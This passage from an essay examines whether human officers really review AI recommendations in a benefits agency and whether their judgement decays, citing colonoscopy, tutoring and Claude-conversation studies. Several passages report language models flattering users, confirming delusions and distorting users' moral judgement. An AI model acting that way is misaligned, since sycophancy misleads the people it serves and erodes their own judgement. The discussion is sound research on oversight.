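The wording of these laws and proposals differs, but together they suggest five conditions for a real review. Each condition has a counterpart in the philosophical accounts of control and ownership.

| Condition | Legal source | Philosophical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The Tameside duty to inquire | Receptivity to reasons |
| Competence | Awareness of a system's limits under Article 14 | Tracing to someone who understands the system |
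| Time | Review before the decision takes effect | The opportunity to respond to reasons |
| Authority to depart | The power to override and the rule against fettering | Regulative control |
| Independence | The Joint Committee on Human Rights' demand for an objective view | Ownership through one's own value judgements |

Time is the easiest to check. If reading a disability file properly takes 15 minutes, an agency with 40,000 claims a year needs 10,000 hours of reading, or about six full-time officers. At four minutes a claim, it needs fewer than two. A manager who budgets for two officers has decided that most files will not be read properly, even if the training manual calls for careful review.

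The accounts disagree most about whether the officer's judgement must be independent. Zeiser would want the officer to understand and accept the values behind the decision. Those who would leave decisions to the better judge will see little point in an independent opinion that is usually worse than the model's. If Zeiser's account is about authorship and the other is about accuracy, they disagree less than they seem to, but an agency may still have to choose between them.

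An officer could meet all five conditions and still not judge. They might have the file, the training, 15 free minutes, full authority and no view about the model, but spend the time on their phone. The conditions make judgement possible and make it fair to blame an officer who doesn't bother to judge. They also don't cover recognition respect. An officer could weigh the evidence carefully and never think about what a refusal would mean for the woman who can't wash without help.

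### The people around the reviewer

The five conditions are mostly about one reviewer and one machine. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks the quality of oversight depends more on how people work together. She draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction between people. If that is right, it isn't enough for an agency to train an officer once and then leave them to oversee a model alone.

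Banks worries that a precise risk score or a well-written draft will discourage professionals from asking each other for advice. Asking a chatbot is a poor substitute. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, on average, and users preferred and trusted the models that did this. An officer who asks a model whether a refusal seems fair may be told that it does, whereas a colleague might ask a question about the case, such as what the sister said.

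Reviewers also need to talk to developers. Officers who notice that the model keeps undervaluing relatives' statements can report the pattern, and developers who watch officers at work may learn why those statements matter. The third relationship Banks identifies is with the people the decisions affect. In the benefits case, a short phone call might reveal that the medical reports stopped because the applicant's doctor retired, which the officer could not have learned from reading the file.

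Banks's account corrects the legal focus on a single designated overseer, but closer relationships won't always improve judgement. In an office where everyone else trusts the model, a newcomer who doubts it can feel foolish. Banks says that professional relationships matter even when they involve conflict. An agency could encourage disagreement by having officers discuss a few disputed files each week, with the model's recommendation hidden until each officer has given a view.

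### Evidence of a real review

Agencies often count how many recommendations their staff override, but it is hard to tell from this count how well staff judge. In the invented example, a perfect reviewer would override only the 50 wrong results out of 1,000. The actual reviewer overrides 53 or 54, of which only 25 are wrong. The two reviewers would look almost identical in a monthly report, even though the actual reviewer leaves more errors than there were before the review. A very low override rate is more suspicious, but it could also mean that the system is excellent.

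Planted errors are more informative. The agency could take closed files whose correct outcome it has established, attach a wrong recommendation to some of them and mix them into officers' ordinary work. It should also plant correct recommendations, to measure how often officers wrongly overturn them. The test files would not affect anyone's benefits. Twenty planted errors per officer would give only a rough estimate, since an officer who caught ten could easily have a true catch rate anywhere from 30% to 70%. Planting 400 across the whole office would give the office's overall rate to within about five percentage points either way.

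The agency could also test whether officers' decisions depend on the claim or on the recommendation. It could give the same closed file to many officers and randomly show each one a recommendation to approve or to refuse. Suppose 85% refuse when the model recommends refusal and 25% when it recommends approval. The recommendation has then changed the refusal rate by 60 percentage points on identical facts. Some influence is reasonable if the model is reliable, particularly on a borderline file. But if a similar shift occurred with claims that the file plainly supported, it would be hard to argue that the officers had judged them.

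A test of authorship must also look at individual decisions. The software can record whether the officer opened the sister's statement and whether they recorded a provisional decision before seeing the model's. These records can prove that a review was not real, but not that it was, because an officer can open a document without reading it. A supervisor could therefore pick a few recent refusals and ask the officer to explain them using the file but not the draft letter. An officer who had considered the claim could say why the sister's statement didn't change the result, while one who had only approved the letter would have to work it out on the spot.

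The agency should also check what happened to officers who disagreed with the model. If each disagreement led to an investigation or a missed target, the agency has good reason to suspect that officers stopped disagreeing for reasons unrelated to the claims. If the tests showed that officers nearly always followed the recommendation whatever was in the file, a British agency could no longer call the refusals human decisions. It would have to give applicants the safeguards in Article 22C, and because their files contain health data, it might not be allowed to decide their claims this way at all.

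## Whether judgement decays when machines exercise it

An officer who has signed a model's letters for five years may do badly on such tests because they have forgotten how to judge a claim, or never learned. More time and authority can't fix that. If it happens to many officers, human control will weaken the longer the agency uses the model, even if its rules stay the same.

### Judgement as a skill

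Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people become builders by building and become just by doing just acts. He thought that practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires, took years of experience, and that this was why a young person could be an excellent mathematician but not practically wise. He also noticed that building badly makes people bad builders. Practice therefore needs correction, and an officer who never hears which refusals a tribunal overturned may repeat the same mistake for 20 years.

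Engineers met a similar problem in automated plants and aircraft. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers operators who monitor an automatic system and take over when it fails. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Experts who only monitor the process gradually become novices again, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

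Knowledge fades too, and people develop it only by using it and seeing whether it works. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which nobody could expect later generations to have. A benefits agency could have the same problem. Officers who decided claims by hand before the model arrived may spot its odd recommendations, but their replacements may not, because they will have seen only finished letters.

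Monitoring is hard even for someone who never has to take over. Managers install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

Vallor's *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) extended the worry to moral skills, with examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots. Brian Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. A soldier whose weapon decides when to hold fire, for instance, gets no practice at restraint. Vallor thinks people need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and a virtuous character, so losing them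 would affect much more than one task. She accepts that technology could also improve these skills, but thinks market and cultural forces don't currently favour this.

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticises Vallor's focus on individuals and argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do. For example, an agency might keep all its thoughtful officers but abolish the weekly meeting where they argued about difficult cases. The agency would lose a way of correcting itself, even though its officers were as wise as before.

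John Danaher's "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) is about citizens more than officials. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms shape or settle public decisions. He argued that such decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in and understand the procedures behind them, so algorithms that citizens can't understand threaten legitimacy even if their decisions are good. He doubted that either resisting these systems or adapting to them would fully work.

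Danaher's argument doesn't require anyone's judgement to decay, since a system could be too complicated for even the sharpest citizen to understand. But most citizens don't understand tax law either, and rely on lawyers, journalists and welfare advisers who do. If those people lost their skill because machines did their work, nobody could scrutinise the decisions on the public's behalf, and the problem he describes would get worse.

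### What the claim says

The claim that judgement decays has three steps:

1. When a machine makes a judgement, the people who used to make it practise less.
2. People who practise less lose the skill, and newcomers never acquire it.
3. People without the skill are less able to notice the machine's mistakes, take over from it or reach a decision of their own.

People in that position have more reason to rely on the machine, which leaves them with even less practice. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students who use generative AI, calls this a "cognitive debt cycle", but presents it as a possibility rather than a finding. It also reports that students did not automatically become more responsible users as they advanced in their studies or gained experience with AI.

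Any of the three steps can fail. Officers would get plenty of practice if they decided every claim before seeing the model's answer. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, survive long breaks. And supervising a machine may not require the skill that people have lost. For example, a manager who can no longer type quickly can still judge whether a letter is good.

Much of the evidence people cite on whether judgement decays measures only how well people perform while using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several studies of this kind. In a trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4, now an old model, scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. In other experiments, doctors became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But a doctor who follows a bad suggestion might still diagnose well without the AI,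 so researchers have to test people without it to detect decay.

### Doctors without their AI

Sánchez's search found only one study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and switched it on only on certain days. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

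The fall is large, and it remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and other things changed in the same months. The analysis included 795 examinations from the earlier period and 1,382 from the later one, counting those done with and without AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

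Healthcare in Europe (2025) reports a detection rate of 25.3% on days with AI, which is also lower than the rate before AI arrived. If doctors' loss of skill explained the whole fall, the AI must have failed to make up for it, although such tools have raised detection in randomised trials. It seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had less time for each patient.

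Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
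| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Between the first period and the last, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The harm might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. If so, the cause was probably a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Doctors who are used to a box appearing around each polyp may search the screen less, and an earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled less when they used such a tool.

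The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a real loss, however. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their detection without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period, which could hide a decline.

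AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so the result is only suggestive.

### Students without their AI

In a widely discussed study, "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

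People have little reason to remember sentences they didn't compose, so the poor recall is not surprising. It suggests that they hardly wrote their essays themselves, but not that they had become worse writers. The evidence of a lasting effect comes from a final session in which ChatGPT users had to write unaided. Only 18 participants remained by then, as *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026), Stanković, Hirche and colleagues argue for a more conservative reading of the results.

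Larger trials of whether students learn more or less with AI seem to contradict each other. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes a Google trial with 1,763 secondary school students. Teachers built the company's Gemini tutor into their maths lessons for eight weeks, and scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which would move an average student ahead of about 60% of the comparison group.

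In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (October 2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomised access to a tutor among 2,379 students at a large American university. Students with access got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than those in other sections of the same course, enough to move an average student behind about 64% of the others. The estimated loss across all courses was smaller, at 0.29, and less certain. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts this trial with a middle-school trial by the same researcher that had more hopeful results, so the researcher's outlook is unlikely to explain the loss.

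How the tutors responded to students might explain the difference. In Sierra Leone, Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in only 2%. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates given off-the-shelf AI still did better on unaided tests, immediately and a week later. Their essays, which tested higher-order skills, hardly changed. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that students with unrestricted access to a tutor did better than students who had to read the material first.

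What the AI replaces seems to matter more. At the American university, participation in the online course system fell by 0.90 standard deviations, so the tutor may have displaced work that would have taught students more. The students in Fischer and colleagues' study put as much effort into reading as before. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design AI tools for their own classes and found no detectable fall in engagement. Most of those instructors made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer.

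| Trial | Students | Use of AI | Change in results (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghahramani | 1,763 in secondary school | In lessons that teachers led | +0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 at 19 universities | Tools that instructors designed | +0.26 to +0.32 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Off-the-shelf AI while studying a new topic | +0.27 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 at university | A tutor alongside a textbook | +0.23 |
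| Liu and colleagues | 2,379 at one university | A tutor built into the course | −0.37 |

These trials fit the idea that people learn less when they practise less, but not the assumption that using AI always reduces practice. Unsupervised use may be worse for learning than the average trial suggests. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could answer for them and did worse on later supervised tests of what they remembered.

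All of these students were still learning a skill, so the results apply more to the agency's new recruits than to an officer with 20 years' experience. Final grades are also an imperfect measure of skill, because they often reflect coursework as well as exams.

### Evidence about moral judgement

Deciding how much a sister's word should count is a moral judgement, which is very different from finding a polyp or passing a maths test. Researchers have studied moral judgement far less than those skills, and mostly while people were using AI.

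*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which an AI model rated.

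Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. In 0.076% of conversations, the AI did something that could badly distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion. Users severely outsourced their moral judgement in fewer conversations, though still more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

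Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual harm, and in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, they found signs that someone had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that the AI wrote for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They detected no case in which a user's value judgement had become inauthentic. That is only slightly reassuring, because someone who has absorbed a machine's values has no reason to complain about it.

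The study measured what happened in single conversations, not whether people's abilities declined. Sharma and colleagues stress that someone can be disempowered without losing any ability. In their example, a person who values a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their position, they have been disempowered, even though they could still write an accurate one themselves.

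Myra Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing moral judgement itself in "Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence" (2026), which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites. In their experiments, people who consulted a flattering model about a personal conflict became less willing to repair it and more convinced that they were right. This suggests that AI can distort the moral judgement someone consults it about, but not that the same person would judge their next conflict worse without AI. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *TWCF Project Description*, from the Australian National University, treats it as an open question whether automating moral decisions diminishes moral skill.

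### Skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without losing control of their lives. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to perceive the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values.

Moral judgement looks like a skill of that kind. A driver soon discovers a satnav's mistake because she ends up in the wrong street, but an officer who can no longer weigh a relative's statement may never discover that the model weighs it badly. People also need moral judgement to decide which other skills they can safely lose. Vallor's *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017) adds that automation has usually created new and richer kinds of work eventually, but that present conditions may well break this pattern.

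Officers who no longer decide routine claims might have more time for difficult ones, or for questioning the policy behind them. AI can free up time. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, breast screening with AI support found more cancers while the scan-reading workload fell by 44%. But people don't always use the saved time to improve their judgement. FutureEd reports a randomised trial in which some teachers got an AI assistant. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and the students of weaker teachers also did worse in final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that teachers may have used the AI "as a crutch".

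Bainbridge warned that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. People often learn from the easy parts, so an officer who has never decided a simple claim is badly prepared for a complicated one, even with plenty of time to decide it.

AI might also train judgement by asking questions instead of answering them. Before an officer refused the disability claim, for example, the model could ask why the doctor's reports stopped and what the sister had seen that a doctor couldn't. The tutoring trials make this plausible for skills with right answers. Where there is no agreed answer, an officer might only learn to share the model's opinions, including any bad ones.

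Consumers may not want such a model. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues judged to have moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A company that trains on those ratings has little incentive to build a model that asks awkward questions. A benefits agency is better placed, because it can specify a model that makes its officers think, whether or not they like it.

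### Studies that would settle the matter

In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov ask which capabilities humans must retain for when automation is absent or misleading. In the benefits office, officers would need to be able to decide a claim without the model and recognise when its recommendation was wrong.

An agency could test both abilities by randomly assigning its offices to different arrangements for two years. In some offices, officers would work without the model. In others, they would decide each claim before seeing the model's recommendation, and in the rest they would start from its finished letter. Every six months, all the officers would judge the same closed files unaided. The agency would then withdraw the model and test everyone again six months later, to distinguish a loss of skill from a temporary lapse of attention. It should report the results for new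 recruits separately, because they might never develop the skills that experienced colleagues retain.

If officers normally get 12 files in 100 wrong, researchers would need about 1,200 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 16, and more to allow for differences between offices. They should also plant wrong recommendations among the files and check whether the officers whose unaided judgement had declined were the ones who missed them. The studies of doctors and students don't follow the same people from less practice to less skill to worse control of a machine.

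Moral judgement is harder to score because there is no answer key. Researchers could still place a morally important fact deep in a file and record who noticed it. They could also test officers as the agency would test the model, by changing a fact that should matter and then one that should not, such as the applicant's birthplace. Experienced officers from elsewhere could assess the written reasons without knowing which arrangement produced them. If the officers who had started from finished letters did worse than those who had decided first, and still did worse six months after they stopped using the model, that would be the first direct evidence for Vallor's hypothesis.
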